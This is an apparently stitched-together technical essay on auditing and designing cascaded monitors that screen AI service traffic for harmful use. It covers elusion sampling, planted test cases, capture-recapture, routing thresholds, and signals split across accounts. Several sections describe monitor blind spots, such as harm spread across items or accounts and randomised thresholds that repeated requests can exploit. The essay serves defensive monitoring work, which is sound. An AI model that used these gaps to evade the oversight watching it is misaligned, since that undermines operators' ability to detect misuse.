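Sidley, a US law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which the parties agreed to an order requiring a test for missed documents. The test drew its sample from both the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. An AI developer could likewise include exchanges that the second stage cleared in its sample, since that stage may have wrongly cleared some harmful ones.

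*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they found were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such high precision for high recall.

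According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many practitioners came to favor a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide for rare harm, since 2% of 950,000 dropped items is 19,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can measure recall.

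Grossman and Cormack propose sampling 1,600 unread documents, plus 400 that the reviewers rejected and 400 that the company is about to hand over. If all 1,600 are irrelevant, they conclude that at most 0.23% of the unread documents are relevant. Their interval is slightly more cautious than the rule of three. For 950,000 unread documents, the limit is about 2,200 relevant ones. If the review has found 40,000 relevant documents, its recall is at least 95%. For the operator that has found 95 harmful items, the same audit would guarantee only that recall is at least 4%.

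*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to select a language model's answers for review, gives an identity that explains the difference. In monitoring terms it is:

elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall)/(1 − escalation rate)

With a prevalence of 0.01% and an escalation rate of 5%, a filter with 90% recall has an elusion (the share of dropped traffic that is harmful) of 0.001%. A filter that caught nothing would have an elusion of 0.011%, so its operator could still truthfully report that 99.99% of dropped traffic was harmless. Grossman and Cormack accept that for very small percentages "no reasonable estimate can be achieved by sampling".

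Repeating the test after a failure makes it less reliable. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes teams that stop when a sample contains no relevant documents and otherwise continue the review and test again. Each new test gives the team another chance to stop because of a lucky sample. In the monitoring example, a filter with 100 misses passes a 5,000-item test 59% of the time. If the operator's changes don't improve the filter, it will pass at least one of three tests 93% of the time.

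Elusion tests work better when the target is common. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) is a literature review in which a second reader checked 122 of the 591 papers that screening had excluded and found that seven belonged in the review. The researchers estimated that about 21 more remained among the 469 unchecked papers. Since the review included 1,522 papers, its screening recall was about 98.6%.

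### Looking just below the threshold

An operator that suspects most misses scored just below the threshold may read more of the dropped items in that range. To keep the estimate unbiased, it then has to weight each finding by the number of dropped items that finding represents.

Suppose 50,000 of the 950,000 dropped items scored just below the threshold. The operator reads 4,000 of them and 1,000 of the other 900,000. Each harmful item found near the threshold then counts as 12.5 misses, and each one found elsewhere counts as 900. If the operator finds three near the threshold and none elsewhere, it will estimate 37.5 misses and a recall of 72%. But there could still be up to 2,700 misses elsewhere, nearly five times as many as the uniform audit allowed in total. This plan saves work only if low-scoring items are safe, and the audit reads too few of them to test that well.

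*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the default moderation on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. The researchers read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of those, for a recall of 22%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers agreed with 84% of the labels. The 1985 study of lawyers also found high precision and low recall.

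To see why the automated part of the system misses posts, Singh and colleagues looked for unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 that were unsafe. An image classifier had scored 22 of these between 0.55 and the threshold. The other 14 scored high only in categories that the moderation rules ignored, so an audit of near misses would have found none of them. The true share of misses like these 14 may be higher, because the researchers chose posts that resembled ones the system had already caught.

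A pilot audit can help an operator decide how to divide reading between records that an AI flagged and records that it didn't, as in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026). For one set of LinkedIn labels in that paper, misses accounted for an estimated 91% or so of the bias in the results, based on a pilot of 350 records, so the second round of reading covers only unflagged records. Small pilots can mislead, however. In a synthetic test where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimate was 45% with a pilot of 400 records and 21% with a pilot of 1,500.

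### Planting known cases

The operator can avoid the problem of low prevalence by planting exchanges it knows to be harmful in the traffic and counting how many the filter escalates. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known positives are enough to estimate a scanner's recall to within about 8.5 percentage points if the true recall is around 85%. Using 100 known positives takes far less work than reading 270,000 random items.

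Recall measured on planted cases applies only to the kinds of harm that the operator thought to plant. Suppose the filter catches 95 of 100 planted cases, but half of the real harmful cases are of other kinds, and it catches only 20% of those. Its true recall is then about 58%. Pramod and colleagues argue that nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance, so results on their benchmark probably overstate real safety. Planted cases also have to be as hard to recognise as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when the operator has seen only the real cases that the filter caught.

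Planted cases are better for comparing versions of a filter than for estimating its recall on real traffic. If an update lowers the share of planted cases that the filter escalates, the operator knows something has gone wrong, even if neither the old share nor the new one is a good estimate of that recall.

### Running the strong monitor on everything

The operator could send all traffic to the second stage for a trial period. In the example, this means a million strong checks a day instead of 50,000. Doing this one day a month would raise the monthly number of strong checks by 63%, which may be acceptable. The operator could also continuously audit a random sample of dropped traffic with the strong monitor.

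The trial reduces the work for human reviewers. If the strong monitor flags 1% of dropped items, people have 9,500 to read instead of 226,000. If eight of the 9,500 prove harmful and the filter caught 95 harmful items that day, its recall was at most 95/(95 + 8), or 92%.

The recall figure is an upper limit because the strong monitor also misses some harmful items. If it detects only half of the harmful items that the filter drops, the filter dropped about 16, and recall was 86%. The strong monitor's recall on escalated traffic isn't a reliable estimate of its recall on dropped items, since it probably does worse on cases that the filter missed. If neither monitor can detect some kind of harm, running the trial for longer won't reveal it.

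### Estimating the total from two monitors

Capture-recapture is an attempt to count even the cases that both monitors miss. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For two monitors that read the same traffic, the formula is:

estimated total = (cases caught by A × cases caught by B)/(cases caught by both)

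If monitor A catches 90 harmful exchanges, monitor B catches 80, and 72 of those exchanges are caught by both, the estimated total is 90 × 80/72 = 100. Together the monitors catch 98, so about two are missed by both.

The formula assumes that B is equally likely to catch a case whether or not A caught it. If there were 50 more harmful exchanges of a kind that neither monitor detects, the counts and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 150.

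A milder kind of dependence arises when some cases are harder for every monitor. In Google DeepMind's tests, both the Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more rewritten attack prompts than ordinary short ones. If there were 100 attacks of each type, and the two monitors' misses were independent within each type, about 9.5 attacks would escape both monitors, but capture-recapture on the pooled counts would estimate 6.4. Dependence has the opposite effect when two monitors specialise in different harms. They will catch few of the same cases, so the formula will overstate the misses.

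Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested uncorrelated errors as the reason their first stage removed false alarms, but capture-recapture needs independent *misses*.

The operator also can't use a cascade's ordinary logs, because the second stage reads only what the first has escalated. A has already caught everything B catches, so the formula returns A's count as the total and puts A's recall at 100%, which is verification bias again. Both monitors have to read the same unfiltered traffic, or at least the same random sample of it.

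### Errors in the audit's own labels

All these calculations understate missed harm if the auditor overlooks some of it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for drug trials that find no side effects, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an auditor recognises only a share s of harmful items, the upper limit on the rate of harmful items after n items judged clean rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s).

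| Share of harm that the auditor recognises | Misses possible after 5,000 clean items | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 570 | 14% |
| 59% | 970 | 9% |
| 20% | 2,850 | 3% |

The 59% is human reviewers' average recall in a legal document study cited by Grossman and Cormack. The 20% comes from *Catching One in Five* (2026), which measured a language model that judged the work of transaction agents in live use. Either auditor may do better on a different task, but an operator shouldn't assume that people or models label perfectly without testing them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume error-free labels for their main results, and extend one of those results to auditors whose recall is known to exceed some minimum.

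False alarms are easier to deal with than missed cases. A language model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items would produce about 270 false alarms in an audit of 270,000 items, and a person could read all of them.

An operator that wanted to avoid the reading could use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the standard correction for a classifier with known error rates:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate)/(recall − false positive rate)

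*Catching One in Five* applies the correction to a judge that flags 10% of cases and has a recall of about 20%. Depending on the false positive rate, the true share of defective cases would be between 29% and 56%. But if the judge flags nothing, the correction has no flags to work from, and the result is almost no evidence of how many defects there are.

When harm is rare, the estimator works only if the operator knows the auditing model's false positive rate more precisely than is possible. Suppose the auditing model has a recall of 80% and the operator is wrong about its false positive rate by 0.001 percentage points. Over 950,000 dropped items, that error shifts the estimate by 12 misses, enough to change the filter's estimated recall from 100% to 89%. Having people confirm every flag is much safer.

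The operator should also measure the auditor's accuracy on exchanges that the filter didn't escalate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a keyword screen to look for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. The screen flagged a fraction of a percent of the reports. The researchers examined all the flagged reports in detail and asked a single question about each report in a large random sample of the rest. They warn that the same correction for classifier error can't be used for both groups. An auditor who reliably recognises harm in escalated exchanges, where it tends to be obvious, may do much worse on the others.

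Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing the samples and hiding from reviewers which pile each document came from. This matters in monitoring too, because an auditor who knows the filter dropped an item has reason to expect it to be harmless. The operator can add known harmful items to the mixed sample to measure how many the auditor recognises.

### When the harm is in the combination

An auditor who reads items individually will correctly label every part of a combined case harmless. In the earlier example, 50 harmful accounts each showed two uncommon signs in separate items, and a filter with too high a threshold dropped all of those items. An auditor who made no mistakes could read every dropped item, one at a time and in random order, and report no misses. Measured recall would be perfect even though the filter had missed all 50 accounts.

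Singh and colleagues' Bluesky audit had a mild version of this problem because annotators read each reply without the post it answered. They often noted that they needed more context, and they agreed with Bluesky's labels on 91% of original posts but only 72% of replies. Many of the replies involved rudeness or intolerance, and the difficulty of judging these may explain some of the gap.

Giving the auditor several items at once helps only if the sample includes the related ones. If an operator samples exchanges independently at a rate r, it keeps both halves of a harmful pair with probability r². A 1% sample therefore keeps an average of 0.01% of pairs, and it keeps all five parts of a five-part case one time in ten billion. If the traffic contains 100 harmful pairs, the operator would need about 100 such samples to expect one complete pair. Even then, the auditor would have to notice that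 two of, say, 10,000 sampled items belonged together.

To measure missed combinations, operators should sample whole accounts. An operator that keeps every exchange from 1% of accounts will keep 1% of same-account pairs of exchanges. The sample should include both escalated and dropped exchanges, since the filter may have escalated one half of a pair and dropped the other. It also has to cover a long enough period, because a one-day sample would capture only part of a case that took a week.

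Sampling by account makes the audit less informative for the same amount of reading, because the 25 exchanges from one account count as a single observation. With 40,000 accounts of 25 exchanges each, a 1% sample is 400 accounts, or 10,000 exchanges. If all 400 are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400 on the share of harmful accounts, which is 300 accounts. To show that there are no more than ten harmful accounts, the operator would need to read about 9,500 accounts, nearly a quarter of all traffic, and find them all harmless.

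*High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) shows why an operator might want to report recall for accounts as well as for items. In past data, the 25 accounts with the most flagged replies produced 76% of all flagged replies. However, accounts chosen for the *share* of their replies that drew flags went on to draw flags 1.86 times as often. Accounts that post little but are mostly abusive contribute few items, so a monitor can miss them and still have good coverage of items. The 95% interval for the 1.86 ratio is 1.37 to 2.21, with a slightly higher upper end under some settings. The interval comes from resampling whole accounts, because replies from the same account are not independent.

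Reading whole accounts is also more intrusive than reading scattered exchanges. Even setting privacy aside, Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical at the scale of modern AI services. An operator could have a language model read the sampled accounts and pass only suspicious ones to people. The operator would then depend on the model's ability to recognise combinations, and would have to measure that ability by planting some and counting how many the model finds.

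Sampling by account fails when the parts of a harmful combination come from different accounts. A 1% sample of accounts includes both accounts in a pair only 0.01% of the time, so the operator has to sample groups of linked accounts or clusters of related requests. If the parts fall into different groups, the audit will probably miss the combination for the same reason the monitor did.

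## Thresholds and routing rules that lower the risk

If a filter misses too much, an operator can lower its threshold, change the rule that picks items for the second stage, or keep more of what the filter drops. The best choice depends on how much a strong check costs and what it is likely to find.

The usual threshold compares the two:

escalate if p × L × r > c

Sending an item to the second stage is worthwhile when the probability that it is harmful, p, exceeds c/(L × r). Here L is the loss that catching a harmful item would avert, r is the second stage's recall on such items, and c is the cost of a second-stage check, including the trouble caused by its false alarms. If a check costs 1 unit, a catch averts a loss of 125 units and recall is 80%, the threshold is 1/(125 × 0.8) = 1%.

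For severe harms, the formula gives very low thresholds. If a check costs one cent and a catch averts a loss of $10,000, the threshold at the same recall is 0.000125%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the average exchange's probability of being harmful is 80 times the threshold, so the operator should send everything to the second stage. An operator who escalates only 5% is in effect working within a fixed budget, and the best plan is then to rank items by p × L × r and escalate from the top until the budget runs out.

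Kramár and colleagues use a version of this method for the Gemini cascade. They start with a plan that sends every input to the language model, then remove calls, beginning with those whose removal adds the least error on validation data. Inputs that no longer go to the language model keep the probe's classification, which is "harmless" for the lowest scores and "harmful" for the highest. Some removals reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

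This method calculates total error as a sum over single inputs, so it assumes that reading one input never changes the value of reading another.

### What a part is worth later

That assumption fails when only a combination of signs indicates harm. In the earlier conjunction example, 50 harmful accounts in a million each show sign A in one item and sign B in another. About 10,000 harmless accounts also show sign A, and 100 of those show both signs.

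A strong classifier that reads only the item with sign A can't distinguish harmful accounts from harmless ones. Its recall on that item is close to zero, so the usual formula gives the item almost no value and the filter drops it. The filter also drops the item if the operator mistakenly uses the classifier's ordinary recall of 80%, because the result is 0.5% × 125 × 0.8 = 0.5 units and a check uses 1 unit.

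But the item may become useful when the other part arrives:

value of a part = p × L × r₁ + q × (p₂ × L × r₂ − c)

The first term is the usual one, where r₁ is the recall on the part alone. In the second term, q is the probability that the other part arrives, p₂ is the probability of harm given both parts, and r₂ is the recall of a check run on both parts together.

Of the 10,050 accounts with sign A, 150 also show sign B, so q is 1.5%. A third of those 150 are harmful, so a check on both parts is worth 33 units, or 32 after subtracting the 1 unit the check uses. The item with sign A is therefore worth about 0.015 × 32, or 0.48 units.

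At that value, the item is worth a short record, which requires far less than 0.48 units, but not a strong check. An operator who uses a single threshold for both decisions keeps only items that justify a strong check, so the threshold is much too high for keeping evidence.

The threshold can also be too high for escalation if only the second stage keeps records. If the loss were three times as large, escalating the item with sign A would be worth about 1.5 units, more than the check costs, even though the check would find nothing wrong.

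The same formula applies to the pure interaction with 10,000 types of item, where harm occurs only when an item's one partner follows it. Each first item is worth 0.0001 × (100 − 1), or about 0.01 units. Because all first items have the same value, no threshold can pick out the useful ones. Keeping everything is worthwhile only if a record takes less than a hundredth of the resources of a strong check and the operator can recognise partners with little compute when they arrive.

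The formula only works if the operator can estimate q and p₂, which they can't do for a combination that nobody has thought of.

### Five routing rules

In the table, s is the first stage's score and S is the second stage's.

| Rule | What happens to an item | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | If s > t, the second stage decides. Otherwise the item is dropped. | Every part that scores below t |
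| Two thresholds | If s ≤ t₁, harmless. If t₁ < s < t₂, the second stage decides. If s ≥ t₂, harmful. | The same parts, and confident false alarms |
| Median band | If s ranks between the (50 − k/2)th and (50 + k/2)th percentiles, the final score is (s + S)/2. Otherwise it is s. | The most suspicious items, when harm is rare |
| Weighted sum | If s > t, the final score is 0.55s + 0.45S. Otherwise the first stage decides alone. | Parts below t, and cases where the first stage outvotes the second |
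| Confirmed harmless | If the first stage and another cheap test give the same harmless verdict, it stands. Otherwise the second stage decides. | Cases that both cheap tests misread |

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues put the share of inputs that score between the thresholds at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure would explain more of the fiftyfold saving they report.

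Oldfield and colleagues use a symmetrical version in their cascade of activation terms. The cascade stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm leaves the band between τ and 1 − τ, so only ambiguous inputs reach the terms that multiply activations together. If harm depends only on an interaction between two activations, a well-calibrated linear probe gives every input the base rate of harm. Suppose τ is 10%. If half of all inputs are harmful, the probe gives 50%, and the cascade goes on to the terms that can detect the interaction. If only 0.01% are harmful, the probe gives 0.01%, and the cascade stops before reaching those terms.

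The median band comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who also tried sending the language model the inputs with the highest or the lowest scores. Using the median band worked most consistently on their balanced test sets, but they say they would not recommend it for a deployed system.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the weighted sum in their production cascade, with both scores expressed as log odds. The probe therefore affects the result twice. Suppose the system flags exchanges with a final score above zero. If the probe gives −2 (a 12% chance of harm) and the classifier gives +2 (88%), the final score is −0.2 and the exchange passes. With the same probe score, the classifier would have to give a chance of harm above about 92% for the system to flag the exchange.

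The last rule comes from *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to tell whether an alarm in a water network came from a cyberattack, a physical fault, a normal change in operation or a faulty sensor. A fast model classifies six hours of simulated sensor readings in about a second. The system accepts its answer only if the answer is a normal change or a faulty sensor, which count as harmless, and a hand-written set of rules gives the same cause. Everything else goes to a large language model, including any case where the fast model fails to answer.

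This reduced the number of cases sent to the language model by 35–38% without lowering accuracy. Half of the test cases had harmless causes, so even a perfect screen could have achieved only a 50% reduction. The design suits a monitor because the first stage never dismisses a case as harmless on its own. But both screening tests use the same prepared summary of the sensor data, and an attack that leaves the summary looking normal can pass both. Mu and colleagues conclude that the language model still needs to review concealed attacks.

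### The same budget for every rule

The conjunction example shows how these rules compare when two signs indicate harm only in combination. Suppose each of the million accounts sends two items, one that may show sign A and one that may show sign B. About 20,100 of the two million items show a sign, and 100 of those come from the 50 harmful accounts. The strong classifier can read at most 10,000 items.

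The cheap filter recognises both signs without error, and assigns a 0.5% chance of harm to every item with a sign and almost none to every other item. The strong classifier is always right when it reads both parts of an account together, but one part alone gives it no information about harm. So if it reads each escalated item separately, no rule that routes single items catches anyone. The table therefore gives results for two better second stages, one that stores the items it has read and one that can open an account's earlier items.

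| Rule | Items escalated | Harmful accounts caught, with memory of escalated items | Harmful accounts caught, with access to earlier items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One threshold, lowered to use the budget | 10,000 | 12 | 25 |
| Two thresholds, with the lower one set to use the budget | 10,000 | 12 | 25 |
| Median band | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, with the threshold lowered to use the budget | 10,000 | At most 12 | At most 25 |
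| Confirmed harmless, with both cheap tests at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random whole accounts | 10,000 | 0.25 on average | 0.25 on average |
| Accounts with both signs on record | 300 | 50 | 50 |

The lowered threshold catches 12 accounts because the budget covers about half of the items with a sign. These items all have the same score, so the operator has to choose among them at random, and both parts reach the second stage only a quarter of the time. If the second stage can open earlier items, it needs to receive only the later part. This doubles the number of accounts caught, but each check then covers up to twice as much text.

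The weighted sum may perform worse than the table suggests. A 0.5% chance of harm corresponds to log odds of −5.3, so the strong classifier would have to assign harm a probability of 99.8% to raise the final score above zero.

Recording each sign and escalating only when both have appeared in an account catches every harmful account, using 3% of the budget and about 20,000 short records. The example favours this rule, because the operator knows both signs and they always appear in the same account. The result doesn't depend much on the signs being independent, though. If 20% of the harmless accounts with sign A also showed sign B, the rule would escalate 4,100 items, still well under the budget.

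Old records are a bigger problem. Suppose they never expire, and every harmless account has a new 1% chance of showing each sign every month. After ten months, about 9,100 harmless accounts have shown both signs, and reading them takes 18,300 checks. An account with both signs is then only about 0.5% likely to be harmful, no more likely than an account with one sign was in the first month.

### Designs for combined signals

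Several changes to a cascade are meant for combinations, and they help with different kinds of signal.

| Design | Pure interaction | Conjunction | Accumulation | What can undo the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | No | Yes, if the second stage reads the parts together | Very little | The cost of many more strong checks |
| Keep low scores and add them up | No | Yes, if the record separates different signs | Yes | Delay, and false alarms from many accounts |
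| Record features and look for known combinations | Yes, for combinations on the list | Yes | Partly | Records that never expire |
| Read a random share of whole accounts | Yes, at the sampling rate | Yes, at the sampling rate | Yes, at the sampling rate | The low sampling rate |
| Add a filter that reads different evidence | Only if that evidence reveals it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Filters that miss the same cases |
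| Re-screen stored traffic | Yes, once someone knows the pattern | Yes | Yes | Delay, storage and a flood of alerts |

All of these rules fail if the system never brings the parts together. When the parts are in different accounts, the operator has to group the accounts or requests first, as Brown and colleagues do with their clusters.

### What a cheap stage should pass on

The theory of decentralised detection, used in designing sensor networks, addresses this problem. Many sensors each observe a little and can send only a limited amount to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. *A Low Communication Rate Scheme for Distributed Detection* (Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom, 1993) considers a system that continually tests a large number of locations, most of them obviously empty. Sending a "no" for each one wastes bandwidth and the fusion centre's processing capacity, so the paper proposes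 that sensors transmit only when they have something informative to send.

Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom developed the idea in *Censoring sensors* (1996). According to *On Bandwidth Constrained Distributed Detection of a Deterministic Signal in Correlated Noise* (2019), their main result is that when communication is limited, a sensor should send its likelihood ratio only when the ratio falls outside a single "no-send" interval. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the target is present than if it is absent.

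A first-stage filter already resembles a censoring sensor in that it sends nothing for most items. But when the filter does flag an item, it escalates it for a resource-intensive reading, whereas the sensor sends only a number. Because a number takes just a few bytes, a filter that sends numbers can report on many more items than it could escalate.

In the conjunction example, the filter would send a ratio of 100 for each sign and nothing for other items. For an account with both signs, the fusion centre multiplies the two ratios to get 10,000, which raises the odds of harm from 1:20,000 to 1:2. It can do this without reading any text, provided the filter also reports which sign it detected.

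The result requires conditionally independent observations. Among harmful cases, one sensor's observation must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among harmless cases. The examples of conjunction and accumulation meet this condition, but the coin flips don't, because in a harmful case the first item determines the second. Each coin flip is uninformative on its own, with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a censoring sensor would never send it. Later work, such as *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015), studies censoring when observations depend on each other.

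The theory also supports the use of thresholds, but the right level for one sensor can depend on the rules the others use. *A Sequential Problem in Decentralized Detection with Communication* (2009) notes that in most versions of the problem, a sensor's best response to the other sensors' rules is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Decentralized Detection with Signaling* (2010) points out that if sensors also receive each other's messages, a sensor no longer faces a classical detection problem, even if all the other sensors' strategies are fixed. Its message then matters partly because it affects later decisions, and the formula for the value of a part adds this effect to the usual threshold.

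### Keeping low scores

When evidence builds up across many low scores, even a very crude record of them is useful. In the earlier example with 25 scores per account, counting escalations at a 5% threshold catches 20% of harmful accounts at a false positive rate of 0.7%.

Suppose the operator instead records whether each score is above the harmless average, and flags accounts where at least 19 of the 25 are. This also takes one bit per item, but it catches 31% at about the same false positive rate. Recording the full scores raises the share caught to 52%. A score fits in one byte, and the account and time take another 15, so a million exchanges a day produce 16 megabytes of records.

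The operator can also keep a single running total for each account. The standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) uses as its benchmark for sensors that can send very little:

new total = max(0, old total + log of the new item's likelihood ratio)

The total can't fall below zero, so years of innocent use don't hide a later change. When the total passes a threshold, the operator investigates the account and resets the total.

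This works, but slowly. With the scores in the example, a harmful account takes about 33 items on average to reach a threshold of 4.6, which corresponds to a hundredfold increase in the odds of harm. A harmless account reaches it about once every 1,400 items, so a million harmless exchanges a day produce about 700 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 9.2 cuts false alarms to about seven a day, but a harmful account then takes about 70 items to reach it. Someone who needs only 25 items to complete a harmful task would usually finish before the alarm.

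A large group of accounts can also reach a high total score from harmless traffic alone. Brown and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up only the k largest scores, but their rule ignores some of the evidence when it is spread over more than k items. For a single account with a moderate number of items, the full total is better.

### Filters that read different evidence

Two different filters together can catch more harmful items than a single filter that escalates the same share of harmless ones. Suppose each filter catches 90% of harmful items when it escalates 5% of harmless ones, and that its scores follow normal distributions. If the operator runs both and escalates whatever either one flags, each filter can escalate only about 2.5% of harmless items to keep the total at 5%. Each then catches 83% of harmful items on its own.

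The two filters together catch 97% of harmful items if their errors are independent, but only 83% if they miss the same items, which is worse than giving one filter the whole budget. When errors are independent, adding the two scores before applying a threshold works best and catches 99%.

These figures concern items that are harmful on their own. A second filter that reads the same single items can't detect a pure interaction, however different its design. To detect one, it needs information that the first filter doesn't use, such as the time since the account's previous request or the number of sessions the account runs at once. The pace of requests in the 2025 espionage operation that used Claude Code may have been such a clue.

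### Reading a random share of accounts

Scores are no help with a pure interaction that nobody has anticipated, but an operator can still find some cases by reading accounts chosen at random:

escalate if s > t, or if the account is in this month's random sample

With a 1% sample, the strong classifier reads everything from 10,000 of the million accounts, so on average it reads 1% of harmful accounts, whatever the signal looks like. If there are 50 harmful accounts, the first month's sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one. If the operator draws a new sample each month and the 50 accounts stay active, a year of samples will almost certainly include at least one. For an operator who already escalates 5% of traffic, the sample increases the number of strong-classifier checks by about a fifth.

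Each harmful account still has only an 11% chance of being read in that year, so random reading gives very little direct protection. It is useful mainly because the operator can learn a new pattern from a single case.

Kramár and colleagues warn that switching a cascade at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet a budget can help attackers, who may repeat a request until they get a favourable result. A repeated request may eventually be checked against the more lenient pair. Random checks on top of a fixed threshold don't create this weakness, because no request gets less scrutiny than the threshold requires.

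### Re-screening stored traffic

When investigators learn a new pattern, they can search old traffic for it. If the operator still has the traffic containing each part of the pattern, this search can find combinations that didn't meet the filter's criteria for escalation at the time, including those whose parts carry no signal individually.

A text classifier can run on stored conversations, but a probe needs the model's internal activations, which take up much more space than the text. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, one layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. A million exchanges a day, at 2,000 tokens each, produce about 33 terabytes of activations, compared with 8 gigabytes of text.

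McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. At that price, keeping the last 30 days of activations from one layer would cost up to $24,000 a month, which a large developer could afford. But the probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found most effective reads every layer, and keeping activations from all 80 layers of the Llama model would cost up to $1.9 million a month. An operator could store only the text and run the model on it again, but the probe would then lose most of its cost advantage.

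Re-screening can also produce too many alerts at once. A new classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 30,000 harmless exchanges in a month's traffic of 30 million. Investigators can start with accounts linked to the case that revealed the pattern, or require several flags from one account before reviewing it. Both approaches can identify accounts that are still active, though they can't undo harm that has already happened.
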